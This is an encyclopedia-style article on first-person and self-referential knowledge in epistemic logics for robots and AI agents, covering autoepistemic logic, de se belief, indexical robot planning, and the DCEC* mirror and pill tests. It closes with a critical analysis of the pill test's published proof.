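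Some philosophers reject Williamson's assumption that a belief that could easily have been false is never knowledge. Neta and Rohrbaugh describe someone drinking pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery. The winner would have secretly poisoned the water if she had lost. She almost lost, yet the drinker seems to know that the water is pure.

Dropping axiom 4 can also change the logic of belief. Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018) removed it from two logics of knowledge and belief, both based on Robert Stalnaker's work, that are equivalent with the axiom. The logic of belief stayed the same in one, but changed so much in the other that its complete axiomatisation uses an infinite hierarchy of coherence constraints.

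### Reasoning from what one does not believe

Axiom 5 for belief does not determine which sentences an agent does not believe. Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, proposed a way to determine this, now called autoepistemic logic. It models an ideally rational agent that reasons about its own beliefs.

Suppose a maintenance office reports every fault to a hospital robot. The robot can accept the premise "if lift 4 were out of order, I would believe that it was". It has no such belief, so it concludes that lift 4 is working. If the office later reports a fault, the robot withdraws the conclusion. A logic is called nonmonotonic if a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

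The difficulty is that the agent's beliefs depend on what it can derive, which depends in turn on what it does not believe. Moore's solution uses fixed points. Guess a complete set of beliefs T. Add to the premises A the sentence Bq for every q in T, and ¬Bq for every q not in T. Then derive everything that follows. If the result is exactly T, the guess was right, and T is a *stable expansion* of the premises. In symbols, with Cn for "all the consequences of":

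T = Cn(A ∪ {Bq : q is in T} ∪ {¬Bq : q is not in T})

The premise about the lift has one stable expansion, in which the robot believes that the lift works. Other premises have several, or none.

| Only premise | Guess "I believe p" | Guess "I do not believe p" | Stable expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| If I believe p, then p. | p follows, so the guess is right. | p does not follow, so the guess is right. | two |
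| If I do not believe p, then p. | p does not follow, so the guess is wrong. | p follows, so the guess is wrong. | none |

An agent with the premise "if I believe p, then p" may believe p only because it believes p. *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics* develops alternative semantics that exclude such circular support. An agent with the premise "if I do not believe p, then p" has no coherent set of beliefs available to it. In *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories*, Gelfond proved that one class of theories avoids both problems and always has exactly one stable expansion, or coherent set of beliefs. Roughly, the sentences of these theories fall into layers, and each layer refers only to beliefs about matters that lower layers have settled.

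The circularity comes from the definition of the belief set. Neither premise in the table is self-referential by Bolander's test, since the arrows lead from each one to shorter sentences and stop.

### "This is all I know"

In Moore's logic, we establish from outside whether a set of beliefs is a stable expansion. The agent has no sentence that means "these are all my premises". Hector Levesque's *All I know* introduced an operator for "only knowing", which lets the agent express this.

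If a robot knows p, then p is true in every world the robot considers possible, but the robot may know much more. Levesque's operator adds the converse, so the robot *only knows* p if the worlds it considers possible are exactly the worlds in which p is true.

Suppose that all the robot knows is that the white block is on the floor. The robot then considers every world where that is true possible. The striped block is in the cupboard in some of these worlds but not in others, so the robot does not know whether it is there. The plain sentence "the robot knows that the white block is on the floor" does not imply this ignorance.

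The definition doesn't require the actual world to be among those the robot considers possible, so it works for belief as well as knowledge. Levesque showed that the possible belief sets of an agent that only believes a given premise are exactly the stable expansions of that premise. The premise "if I do not believe p, then p" has no stable expansion, so "All I believe is that if I do not believe p, then p" is a contradiction in his logic. A sentence of the language can thus express the lack of a stable expansion, which Moore's definition shows only from outside the language.

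### Common knowledge

Suppose a control centre tells robots A and B that a lift is broken. Both receive the message and know that the lift is broken, but B does not know that A knows, because it has no confirmation that A received the message. A confirmation from A would fix this, but then A wouldn't know whether its confirmation had arrived.

Write Ep for "everyone in the group knows p". A sentence p is *common knowledge* if p is true, everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end:

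p, Ep, EEp, EEEp, …

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that many conventions depend on common knowledge. For traffic lights to work, drivers have to know that red means stop, know that other drivers know it, and so on. No finite formula built from K operators can express the whole series, so logicians add an operator, C. Cp is true in a world if p is true in every world that can be reached from it by a series of steps, each leading to a world that some member of the group can't rule out from the current one.

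In the lift example, B can't rule out a world where the lift is broken and A never got the message. In that world, A can't rule out one where the lift works. Two steps therefore lead to a world where the lift works, so it is not common knowledge that the lift is broken.

For a single robot that satisfies axioms T and 4, common knowledge is equivalent to knowledge, because Kp implies KKp, which implies KKKp, and so on. Deep nesting can still require a lot of computation.

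### A machine state that contains itself

In *Towards a Computable & Harnessable Model of Consciousness* (2018), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord looked for a machine that would form an endless series of beliefs about its own seeing without anyone artificially building the series in. At least under some conditions, an agent looking at a flower should believe that it sees the flower, then that it sees that it sees the flower, and so on.

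Govindarajulu and Bringsjord adapt an abstract computer that Kolmogorov and Uspensky described in 1958. In the adapted version, a state of the machine is a network of nodes, each of which holds a formula or a rule of inference. At every step the program reads and replaces only the active patch, which is the set of nodes within a fixed distance of a focal node. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord then allow a node to hold a whole state, including the one it belongs to. Standard set theory rules out objects that contain themselves, but some alternative set theories allow them.

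The agent believes every formula in the active patch of its state, and every formula in the active patches of any states inside that one. Now take a state S with these four formulas in its active patch:

- x sees the flower
- x sees φ
- x = S
- φ = S

The agent x is the state S, and what it sees, φ, is also S. Since S is a state in which x sees the flower, x sees itself seeing the flower. S is also a state in which x sees φ, so we can repeat the step any number of times.

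Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that this follows from their definition of belief, but they don't write out the derivation, and the definition alone doesn't seem to be enough. The only state inside S is S, so the definition yields the same four formulas at every level. To reach the belief "I see that I see the flower", the machine needs another rule that leads from "x sees S" to "x sees that whatever S contains is true". Axiom 4 needs no extra rule, because an agent can use it to derive each sentence in its series from the one before.

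Govindarajulu and Bringsjord modified their theorem prover, ShadowProver, so that a state contains a reference to itself, which they describe as an approximation of a state that literally contains itself. They also require a useful model of consciousness to act in a non-trivial way over long periods and to form beliefs about other agents. They leave open whether their machine can do the first, and they omit any demonstration of the second.

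## Beliefs about oneself as oneself

For robot 7, axiom 4 is K₇p → K₇K₇p, which means that if robot 7 knows p, then robot 7 knows that robot 7 knows p. This differs from what a person means by "I know that I know it." If robot 7 has lost the record of its serial number, it can know that it knows p without knowing that robot 7 knows p. To describe such a robot, a logic needs an equivalent of "I".

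### Three kinds of belief

Suppose robot 7 worked the night shift in a warehouse and is now leaking oil. It could come to believe this in three ways.

- ***De dicto*:** An inspection report states that the robot on the night shift is leaking oil. Robot 7 believes the report but doesn't know which robot was on the night shift.
- ***De re*:** Robot 7 sees a robot on a security monitor with a puddle of oil under it. It believes that that robot is leaking, but doesn't recognise itself.
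- ***De se*:** Robot 7 detects that the pressure in its own hydraulic system is falling, and believes "I am leaking oil."

These beliefs are all true, and all are in fact about robot 7. The report and the monitor give the robot a reason to alert the maintenance team, but only the *de se* belief gives it a reason to drive to the repair bay.

Logicians usually separate *de dicto* from *de re* belief by the position of the quantifier ∃x, "there is an x such that":

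- *De dicto*: B ∃x (x worked the night shift ∧ x is leaking)
- *De re*: ∃x (x worked the night shift ∧ B(x is leaking))

Chisholm (1976) gives the example of the belief that the tallest man is wise. Understood *de dicto*, this belief does not imply that there is some particular man whom the believer takes to be wise.

Moving the quantifier does not produce *de se* belief. The x in the *de re* formula is robot 7, and the formula is true whether or not robot 7 recognises itself on the monitor. In *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Turner (2009) gives a human version in which he sees a man with an ink spot on his collar, doesn't realise that he is looking in a mirror, and says to himself, "His collar is stained."

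Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate three kinds of belief with an agent looking at a flower, who may believe "the second tallest person sees a flower," "that person on the right sees a flower," or "I myself see a flower." They treat these as increasing depths of self-reference. But an agent that doesn't know it is the second tallest person doesn't know that the first belief is about itself, so only an outside observer would call that belief self-referential.

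### The case for a special "I"

Hector-Neri Castañeda introduced a notation for *de se* belief in the 1960s. In one of his examples, a man doesn't know that he has just become editor of the magazine *Soul*. He knows that he is a millionaire, and he thinks the editor is a pauper. The sentence "the editor believes that he is a millionaire" is true if "he" means "he himself". It becomes false if we replace "he" with "the editor of *Soul*" inside the belief. Castañeda wrote "he*" for "he himself" and argued that no name or description can replace it. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord write in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* that the star on the first-person term of DCEC* is a homage to this notation.

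The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical* that some belief of Perry's must have changed when he stopped following the trail. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that belief doesn't explain why he stopped. Nor does the belief "John Perry is making a mess", unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Whatever the description, believing that the so-and-so is making a mess leads him to look in his own cart only if he also believes "I am the so-and-so", which brings back the "I". Feit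 makes the same point about being left-handed. For any description F, someone can believe that the F is left-handed without believing himself to be left-handed.

"Now" and "here" behave in the same way. In another of Perry's examples, a professor knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now. Perry calls beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is "locating beliefs" (quoted in Cohen 2008, *Perry*).

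*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) describes two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If this is possible, then there is something to know beyond all the facts about the world.

### One world and two identical robots

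A small model shows what Lewis's example requires of a logic. Robots a and b are identical and stand in identical repair bays, a in the north bay and b in the south. Both have a complete description of the building, which includes the sentence "Robot a is in the north bay." Neither can see its own serial number.

These robots know all the facts, so in ordinary possible-worlds semantics the only world they can't rule out is the actual one, w. Each robot therefore knows every sentence that is true in w. A robot could fail to know which bay it is in only if it couldn't rule out some other world, and its complete description rules out all the others.

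The accessibility relation can hold between pairs of a world and an agent, rather than between worlds alone. If robot a can't rule out that it is a, or that it is b, then both (w, a) and (w, b) are possible from the pair (w, a). A sentence containing "I" can be true at one of these pairs and false at the other.

| Pair | "Robot a is in the north bay" | "I am in the north bay" |
|---|---|---|
| (w, a) | true | true |
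| (w, b) | true | false |

Robot a knows whatever is true at both pairs, (w, a) and (w, b). It therefore knows that robot a is in the north bay, but not that it is itself there. If it then finds a mirror and reads its serial number, it rules out (w, b). It has learned which robot it is, although there was only one possible world both before and after.

Philosophers call such a pair a centred world. Lewis extended the idea into a general theory of belief. On his view, as Turner explains, belief is a relation to a property, not to a proposition. Once robot a has read its number, it ascribes to itself the property of being in the north bay. Perry kept ordinary propositions as what people believe and put the first person into the *way* they believe them. On his account, everyone who would say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of mental state, but each believes a different proposition.

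Robert Stalnaker objected to Lewis that ordinary worlds are enough, if we count worlds as different when they differ only in who is who. Suppose we add a world w′ in which the two robots have swapped places and serial numbers. "The robot with serial number a is in the north bay" is true in both worlds, so the description of the building doesn't exclude w′. But the robot that is actually in the north bay is in the south bay in w′. If it can't tell w from w′, it doesn't know where it is, and we can represent that without pairs. The robots then no longer know every fact, because they don't know which machine has which serial number. Stalnaker would say the same of Lewis's gods. His method gives a logic a second way to represent a robot that doesn't know which robot it is, and some of the logics below depend on this method.

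### A robot that does not know where it is

Adding a time to the pairs makes them useful for planning. *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (Lesperance and Levesque, 1990) evaluates each formula at an index (w, a, t) of a world, an agent and a time. An index (w′, a′, t′) is possible from (w, a, t) if, as far as agent a knows at time t in w, the world may be w′, the agent itself a′ and the time t′. Know(φ) is true at an index if φ is true at every index possible from it.

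The language has the terms **self** and **now** for the agent and time of the index. "Here" needs no separate term because it means the position of self. To talk about someone else, one writes By(a, φ), which evaluates φ from a's point of view. Lesperance and Levesque require the accessibility relation to be reflexive and transitive, which gives axioms T and 4 but not 5, so their logic can represent a robot with a stuck sensor without contradiction.

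Their example is a robot called ROB on a grid of squares. It can move forward one square, turn 90 degrees, sense whether there is an object on its own square, and pick up or put down an object there. It can pick up an object only if it isn't already holding something. Suppose ROB and an object are both at (2, 3), and ROB's gripper is empty. What must ROB know to be able to pick up the object?

ROB, a robot, can act on an object if it knows "there is an object here", even if it knows nobody's coordinates. Knowing that the object is at (2, 3) is not enough, because ROB may think that it is at (5, 1). Nor is knowing that there is an object where ROB is, because the robot may not know that it is ROB. To represent this last case, the possibility relation has to be able to change the agent as well as the world. Robert Moore's earlier theory of action required the robot to know of ROB that ROB's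 action would succeed. Lesperance and Levesque, who set out to improve on the theory, show that such knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient.

The position of an object on another square relative to the robot is the object's absolute position minus the robot's, rotated to allow for the direction the robot faces. If ROB is at (2, 3), facing along the second axis, and a box is at (2, 4), the difference is (0, 1), which rotates to (1, 0), one square straight ahead. If ROB knows that there is an object at (1, 0) relative to itself and that it is holding nothing, it can move forward and pick the object up without knowing any of the numbers used in the calculation.

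Maps connect the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose ROB has a map on which the only star-shaped object in the area is at (2, 3), but it doesn't know where it is on the map. It senses a star-shaped object on its own square and concludes "I am at (2, 3)." We can prove in the logic that the plan works, because "here" and "(2, 3)" are terms in the same language and the robot can discover that they are the same place. Lesperance and Levesque contrast this with an earlier indexical version of the situation calculus, which simply added indexical entities to its list of objects.

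In their later article, Lesperance and Levesque (1995), in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action*, draw the general conclusion that action usually requires indexical knowledge, not objective knowledge. Even exact relative positions are often more than a robot needs. If it knows only that there is an object at most k squares ahead, it can alternate between moving and sensing until it finds the object. The 1990 paper leaves open how to define the action "go to where the object is" in general, since the best one can say is that the robot must know some procedure that will get it there. (Knowing which action to take raises problems of its own, even for a robot that knows perfectly well who and where it is.)

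### Names that change with the speaker

Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern came to the problem in the early 1990s through the names that agents use for each other. In *Naming and identity in epistemic logic part II*, Grove (1995) observes that logics for several agents sometimes ignore the difference between an agent and its name, and he considers practical problems in computer science where the distinction matters.

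*An Egocentric Logic of De Dicto and De Re Knowing Who* (Epstein, Naumov and Tao, 2023) presents a logic whose basic sentences have no subject. "Is leaking" is true or false of an agent in a state, and K(is leaking) is true of an agent that knows this about itself. The models also include a list of who can call whom what. Each entry consists of an agent, a state, a name and the agent to whom the name refers. "My mother" can therefore refer to different people depending on who uses it, "my best friend" can also vary with the state, and "locksmith" can refer to several people even when one speaker uses it in a single state.

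With this list, "I" is a name that every agent uses for itself in every state, so it requires no special machinery. In one of their proofs, Epstein and colleagues use a model with only this name and show that knowing something about the name's bearer is then the same as knowing it about oneself.

In 1968 Arthur Prior proposed logics whose sentences have no subject, and called them egocentric. Seligman, Liu and Girard added an operator F for "all my friends". If "is online" is true of an agent that is online, then F(is online) is true of an agent whose friends are all online, and KF(is online) is true of an agent that knows that all its friends are online. No symbol in the formula stands for "my", because the language describes the world from an agent's point of view.

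Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023), in *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting*, let names change their bearers from world to world. An agent may then not know its own name, like an adopted child who doesn't know what name she was given at birth. They define two operators for an agent's knowledge about the bearer of a name n:

- Rₙφ (*de re*): the individual that bears n in the actual world has property φ in every world the agent can't rule out.
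- Dₙφ (*de dicto*): in every world the agent can't rule out, whoever bears n there has property φ.

This is enough to represent the robot that knows robot 7's battery is nearly flat but doesn't head for the charger. Suppose there are two robots, one on the left and one on the right. In the actual world, w, the left robot is number 7, and in world u the right robot is. In each world, number 7 has a nearly flat battery and the other robot has a full one. The left robot can't tell w from u. It knows *de dicto* that number 7's battery is nearly flat, because this is true in both worlds. But it doesn't know that its own battery is nearly flat, because in u its battery is full.

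Naumov and Ovchinnikova also prove that neither operator is definable from the other. Adding an operator @ₙ for "it is true of the bearer of n that" makes D definable from R, but R still isn't definable from D.

The newest of these logics concerns awareness of others. Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, describe Ann, who leaves a museum and sees a parked car without knowing that it belongs to the police. She is aware *de re* of a police car. She also learns from her phone that her self-driving taxi has arrived, but it is around the corner, so she is aware of it only *de dicto*. Rules of conduct can depend on this difference. In another example, a robot of a certain series has to introduce itself if a guard becomes aware of it. The rule must refer to *de re* awareness, since a guard who already knew what sort of robot it was would not need the introduction.

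Under one of the axioms, if a robot is leaking, it is aware *de re* of something that is leaking, namely itself. This awareness requires only that the robot know that it exists, as every agent in these models does. The robot may still not know that it is leaking.

### What the egocentric logics lose

In all three systems by Naumov and his co-authors, the possibility relation leads from world to world and keeps the agent fixed. Robot a knows about itself whatever is true of robot a in every world that it can't rule out. In the model with one world and two repair bays, robot a therefore knows that it is in the north bay, so the model does not represent the ignorance that the pairs captured. To represent it, one has to add a second world in which the robots have swapped places, as Stalnaker proposed.

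The robot at the security monitor causes a worse problem. Suppose n is a name that robot 7 bears in the actual world. By definition, Rₙ(is leaking) is true of robot 7 if robot 7 is leaking in every world that it can't rule out. But that is also the definition of K(is leaking), "I know that I am leaking". So in these logics, an agent that knows something *de re* about itself automatically knows it *de se*. The logics can represent a robot that doesn't know its own name, but not one that fails to recognise itself on a monitor. Lesperance and Levesque's relation doesn't have this limitation, since robot 7 can be certain that this particular machine is leaking and still consider it possible that it is itself a different machine.

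The fixed agent has the advantage of keeping the logics simple enough to do without variables and quantifiers, and Naumov and Pavlova give a complete set of axioms for theirs. They take as given which agents in different worlds are the same agent. Their K also satisfies axiom 5, so it suits an agent that is never deceived.

### Whether "I" needs a content of its own

Some philosophers think that Perry's example shows much less than this. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the whole topic is an illusion. Their main argument is that the shopper is like anyone else who knows one thing under two names. Lois Lane wants to talk to Superman but walks past Clark Kent until she learns that they are the same man. Nobody concludes from this that "Clark Kent" expresses a special kind of content. Ofra Magidor makes a similar argument in *The Myth of the De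 Se* (2015).

Ruth Millikan had already questioned the link between indexicals and action in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She argued that an agent does not in general have to take account of the relation between an indexical word and its referent in order to act, and that the relations it must take account of are mostly of other kinds. For example, a robot reaching for a cup needs the cup's distance and direction, and the fact that "I" refers to whoever uses it does not help the robot find them.

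Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, replied that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant. Another reply uses two robots running the same program. If robots 7 and 8 also have the same knowledge base and sensor readings, and both are given the sentence "Robot 7 must stop," they carry out the same computation and send the same command to their motors, so either both stop or neither does. For only robot 7 to stop, the two machines must differ in some way, such as each having its own number stored in a register. Lois Lane's case requires no such difference, because two reporters who both learn that Clark Kent is Superman can both go and talk to him.

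A sceptic can accept the register but deny that it has anything to do with what the robot believes. The computer scientist Haythem Ismail takes roughly this position in *Now*. He agrees with Perry that indexicality is essential for rational action, but he wants to build it into how reasoning and acting interact instead of into the language in which the agent stores its beliefs. In such a design, robot 7's knowledge base would contain only ordinary names, and the part of the program that drives the motors would treat sentences about robot 7 as being about the body it drives.

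This works as long as the register is intact. If a fault wipes it, the robot has to work out which robot it is, using sentences like "either I am robot 7 or I am robot 8". The sceptic could give it an ordinary constant c that stands for the body it drives, so that it can reason about whether c is robot 7. But a constant connected to the motors in that way does everything a robot needs from "I". Cappelen and Dever may well be right that it has no special content, but a designer still has to provide it.

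### Tying the symbol to a body

None of these logics explains how a symbol gets such a connection. In Lesperance and Levesque's semantics, "self" refers to the agent of the index by definition. In a real robot, "self" is a symbol in memory, and whether it is connected to that robot's body depends on the rest of the machine.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) raises the same question about first-person reports from language models. Such a report is about the system that produces it only if "I" refers to that system. The paper predicts that this condition fails in base models, which only complete text and have had no further training that gives them a notion of a self. If a base model continues a sailor's diary with "I am tired", the "I" is the sailor. The paper distinguishes this failure of reference from instability, in which a system's descriptions of itself change with the way the question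 is framed. Instability alone does not prove that "I" fails to refer to the system, because the word might refer to the same system every time while the system describes itself inconsistently.

Justin Brody, Don Perlis and colleagues have proposed grounding a robot's symbol for itself in the robot's own actions, using the idea of an efference copy from neuroscience. When the robot sends a command to its loudspeaker, it keeps a copy and uses it to predict what its microphone will pick up. If the sound matches the prediction, the robot concludes "I said that." If it doesn't, the robot concludes that somebody else spoke. The robot doesn't have to know its name or recognise its voice. Another robot of the same model with the same voice normally won't confuse it, because it has no copy of the other robot's commands.

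The method can fail if another robot says the same words at the same moment. It also applies directly only to the robot's actions, and leaking oil is not an action. The belief "I am leaking oil" depends on a pressure sensor and on a designer's assumption that the sensor belongs to this robot's body. If robot 8 is leaking and a technician has connected its pressure reading to robot 7 by mistake, robot 7 will drive to the repair bay while robot 8 goes on leaking. Robot 7 could catch the mistake by moving its arm and checking whether the pressure changes when it should, which again compares a command with its expected effect.

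## The deontic cognitive event calculus and its tests on robots

DCEC* is the version of the deontic cognitive event calculus that has a term for the first person. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and others at the Rensselaer AI & Reasoning Lab (RAIR Lab) developed it and have used it in two tests of self-consciousness in robots. They claim that no other computational logic can handle modal and self-referential statements as DCEC* does. Whether they are right depends largely on what the rules of DCEC* let a robot conclude about "I".

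### The language

Every term in DCEC* has a sort, much as every variable in many programming languages has a type. Bello and colleagues list sorts for objects, agents, types of action, events, moments, fluents, numbers and sentences. They also list Action as a kind of Event and Self as a kind of Agent. One function combines an agent with a type of action, so action(robot7, wave) is the event of robot 7 waving. DCEC* uses the event calculus predicates to represent when events happen and when fluents hold.

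The star is also a function that maps an agent a to a term a* of sort Self. Inside a's attitudes, a* stands for "I myself." In slightly simplified symbols, B(robot7, now, leaking(robot7)) means that robot 7 believes that robot 7 is leaking, and B(robot7, now, leaking(robot7*)) means that it believes "I am leaking."

| Operator | Reading | What can stand in the place of p |
|---|---|---|
| P(a, t, p) | a perceives at t that p | any sentence |
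| K(a, t, p) | a knows at t that p | any sentence |
| B(a, t, p) | a believes at t that p | any sentence |
| C(t, p) | p is common knowledge at t | any sentence |
| S(a, b, t, p) or S(a, t, p) | a tells b, or tells everyone, that p | any sentence |
| D(a, t, p) | a desires at t that p | "fluent f holds at t′" |
| I(a, t, p) | a intends at t that p | "a* does α at t′" |
| O(a, t, q, p) | if q, then a ought to see to it that p | "a* does α at t′" |

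The grammar therefore builds the first person into intention and obligation. Robot 7 can intend "I stop", but no formula can express that it intends the robot on the monitor to stop. Perry could have beliefs about the messy shopper without noticing that they were about himself, but the grammar cannot express intentions of that kind.

The RAIR Lab rejects replacing the operators with a fluent for belief, belief(a, f), because this would again allow the exchange of names that caused the error in the example of Moe and his knife.

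### The rules

The core version has fifteen numbered rules, one of them in two parts. They fall into six groups.

| Group | Rules | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, knowledge and truth | R1, R2, R4 | An agent knows what it perceives and believes what it knows. What it knows is true. |
| Common knowledge | R3 | If p is common knowledge, then a knows that b knows that c knows that p, and so on to any depth. |
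| Drawing conclusions | R5–R7, R11a, R11b | An agent that knows "if p then q" and knows p also knows q. Similar rules cover belief and common knowledge, and an agent can join two beliefs with "and". |
| Laws of logic | R8–R10 | Some laws are common knowledge, such as the step from "all" to a single instance. |
| Speech | R12 | If a tells b that p, then b believes that a believes p. |
| Action and duty | R13–R15 | An agent that intends an act perceives itself doing it. Duties lead to intentions. Equivalent situations carry the same duties. |

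Rule R14 derives intention from duty. Suppose a robot believes that someone is injured, believes that it itself ought to help if someone is injured, and in fact has this obligation. The robot then knows that it itself intends to help.

The list does not include axioms 4 and 5. Nested knowledge comes mainly from R3, so it covers what is common knowledge. For example, Bello and colleagues make the axioms of the event calculus common knowledge, so a robot knows that it knows them. But if only robot 7 sees a white block on the floor, it follows from R1 that the robot knows the block is there, but not that it knows that it knows this. For that, it would also have to perceive that it perceives the block.

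R14 and R12 also give a robot some access to its own attitudes. Under R14, it knows what it intends. The grammar allows the speaker and hearer to be the same, so under R12 a robot that talks to itself believes that it believes what it has said. The calculus has no counterpart to axiom 5, so it avoids the contradiction that the stuck door sensor produced.

### Printed versions that disagree

There is no single official list of rules. Bello and colleagues mention several dialects of DCEC*, with different versions inside each dialect, and expect to introduce version numbers later. The differences can matter a great deal. Lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola contain two tables of the rules, and R11a differs between them:

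- In the table from the 2014 paper on akratic robots, an agent that believes p and *believes* "if p then q" believes q.
- In the table headed 2019, an agent that believes p believes q if "if p then q" is simply *true*.

The robot with the stuck sensor believes that the door is shut when it is open. In classical logic, a conditional with a false first half is true whatever its second half is, so "If the door is shut, the moon is made of cheese" follows from the fact that the door is open. Under the 2019 wording, the robot therefore believes that the moon is made of cheese, along with everything else. The rule would be safe if it applied only to conditionals provable without premises, but the slide doesn't include that limit.

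The older table words R11a better but has a fault in R5. Its version of R5 goes from knowledge of "if p then q" and knowledge of p to knowledge of r, a sentence that appears nowhere else in the rule. Read literally, the rule implies that a robot that can draw one conclusion knows everything. The 2019 table has q in place of r, which is obviously what was intended. The faults in both tables look like typesetting errors, and I, K and B behave sensibly once we correct them. Still, "provable in DCEC*" has no exact meaning until we specify which table we are using and how we read it.

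### The mirror test

In the mirror test, an experimenter secretly puts a mark on the face of a child or an animal and places it in front of a mirror. A subject that reaches for its own face has apparently recognised itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord engineered a robot called Cogito to pass this test, and Bringsjord and colleagues print the axioms for a simulation of it. In words, they are:

1. If I see another agent do the same thing as me at the same moment, twice, then I know that it is my mirror image.
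2. I know and perceive that I wave left at t1.
3. I know and perceive that I wave right at t2.
4. If I see a red splotch on another agent and believe that this agent is my mirror image, then I believe that I myself have a red splotch.
5. I know that wiping my own forehead removes the splotch.
6. If I intend something to stop being the case, and know that an action of mine will end it, then I intend to do that action.
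7. I do not want to have the splotch.

Cogito waves twice, sees the figure in front of it wave at the same moments, and concludes by the first axiom that the figure is its mirror image. It sees the splotch on the figure, so by the fourth axiom it believes it has one itself. It intends to be rid of the splotch, knows that wiping will remove it, and so intends to wipe. The step from not wanting the splotch to intending to be rid of it needs another formula, and Bringsjord and colleagues mention that they leave out some that connect desire with the other attitudes. The sixth axiom also doesn't fit the core grammar, in which an agent can intend only its own acts, so Cogito's logic must be another of the dialects.

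The fourth axiom is the important one, because it lets the robot infer a belief containing I* from a belief about a figure in a mirror. Turner failed to make this inference when he saw the stained collar. DCEC* can express both beliefs, which is an achievement for a notation. But the robot doesn't discover how mirrors work, because its engineers supply that knowledge.

The first axiom is also too strong. If two robots with the same program face each other with no mirror between them, both wave left at t1 and right at t2, so each "knows" that the other is its own reflection, and by R4 whatever a robot knows is true. If one of them has a red splotch, the other will wipe its own clean forehead. If the axiom led to belief instead of knowledge, the calculus would at least represent this as a mistake.

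### The pill test

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a harder test in 2005. It is one of a family of puzzles in which players work out a fact about themselves from what the others say or fail to say. Floridi wanted to know how you can tell that you are not a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no consciousness. Bringsjord argued in *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness* (2010) that a logic-based machine could pass the test in the foreseeable future.

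Three of five pills are harmless, and the other two are "dumbing" pills, which make whoever takes them unable to speak. Each of three robots gets one pill without knowing which kind. A tester then asks, "Which pill did you receive?", and accepts an answer only with a proof. Robots R1 and R2 have dumbing pills and stay silent. R3 has a harmless one and replies that it doesn't know. It then hears its own voice and can work out that its pill was harmless.

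Floridi's player reasons in the first person throughout. In the passage reproduced in University at Buffalo's *Floridi (2005) quotes* (2009), the player notes that it could not have reported its ignorance aloud "had I taken the dumbing tablet". It knows it spoke because it heard itself and saw the guard react.

Bringsjord and colleagues ran the test twice, once in a simulated world called PAGI World and once on three Nao robots, small humanoids made by Aldebaran.

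| | Simulation | Nao robots |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the pill | A human drops a pill on each robot. | A human taps a sensor on each robot's head. Two robots are already muted. |
| The question | A human types a formula. | A human asks in English, and software translates the question into the same formula. |
| Evidence of having spoken | The control program gives R3 a ready-made formula. | The robot hears itself and updates its knowledge base. |
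| Second attempt at a proof | The human types the question again. | The robot starts it by itself. |

The formula in the first run is K(R3, t4, ¬happens(action(R3, ingestDumbPill), t2)), followed by a question mark, which starts the prover. At first the prover can't settle the formula, and the program displays "I don't know" because the search has failed. The prover has not derived a formula of the form "R3 does not know", so the robot has not inferred its own ignorance within the logic.

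The simulation skips the next step, in which a robot in R3's place would have to hear a sound, feel its loudspeaker vibrate and conclude that the voice was its own. Bringsjord and colleagues say that the prover they used had no operator for perception, so they put in the result by hand, as the knowledge that "I myself said 'I don't know.'" They also question only the robot with the harmless pill, so the simulation has no contrasting case. The test on the Naos is better evidence on both counts, because all three robots try to speak and only one hears anything. But the paper doesn't explain how that robot tells its own voice from another Nao's, the problem that Brody and Perlis tried to solve by comparing sounds with commands.

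### The proof, line by line

The robots start with five assumptions. It is common knowledge that a robot that takes a dumbing pill cannot speak afterwards. R3 knows that it gets one kind of pill or the other, and it knows the order of the moments. The other two assumptions are general principles about what a robot can infer from its own knowledge. If it knows "if p then q" and knows p, it also knows q, and if it knows "if p then not q" and knows q, it also knows "not p".

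Dumb(x) means that x took a dumbing pill at t2, and Spoke(x) means that x said "I don't know" at t4. Outside an operator's brackets, I is the constant for the acting robot, and I* stands for that robot as it thinks of itself.

1. C(t, Dumb(x) → ¬Spoke(x)), for every robot x. This is one of the assumptions.
2. C(t, Dumb(I*) → ¬Spoke(I*)). We may put I* for x because a Self is a kind of Agent.
3. K(I, t4, Dumb(I*) → ¬Spoke(I*)). By R3, each agent knows what is common knowledge.
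4. K(I, t4, Spoke(I*)). The robot gains this after it has spoken.
5. K(I, t4, ¬Dumb(I*)). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by the second principle.

Line 5 means "I know that I myself did not take a dumbing pill." The argument is valid, and it is Floridi's. It doesn't use the assumption that R3 got one kind of pill or the other, which would be needed only to conclude that the pill was harmless.

But the tester asked whether K(R3, t4, ¬Dumb(R3)), which has the name R3 in both places where line 5 has I. We can replace the first I with R3 because it lies outside the knowledge operator, where the fact that I is R3 is enough. To replace the I inside the operator, the robot would have to know that it is R3. The fact alone is not enough there, for the same reason that the identity of Moe and the knife's owner was not.

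Neither the five assumptions nor the rules provide this. The star occurs only in R13 and R14, and no rule leads from a* to a. Yet Bringsjord and colleagues write that the assumptions, line 4 and the rules suffice to prove the tester's formula, and that they checked this with a prover. Either the software contained a further premise such as "I am R3", or it treated I, I* and R3 as the same name, in which case the star had no effect on the result.

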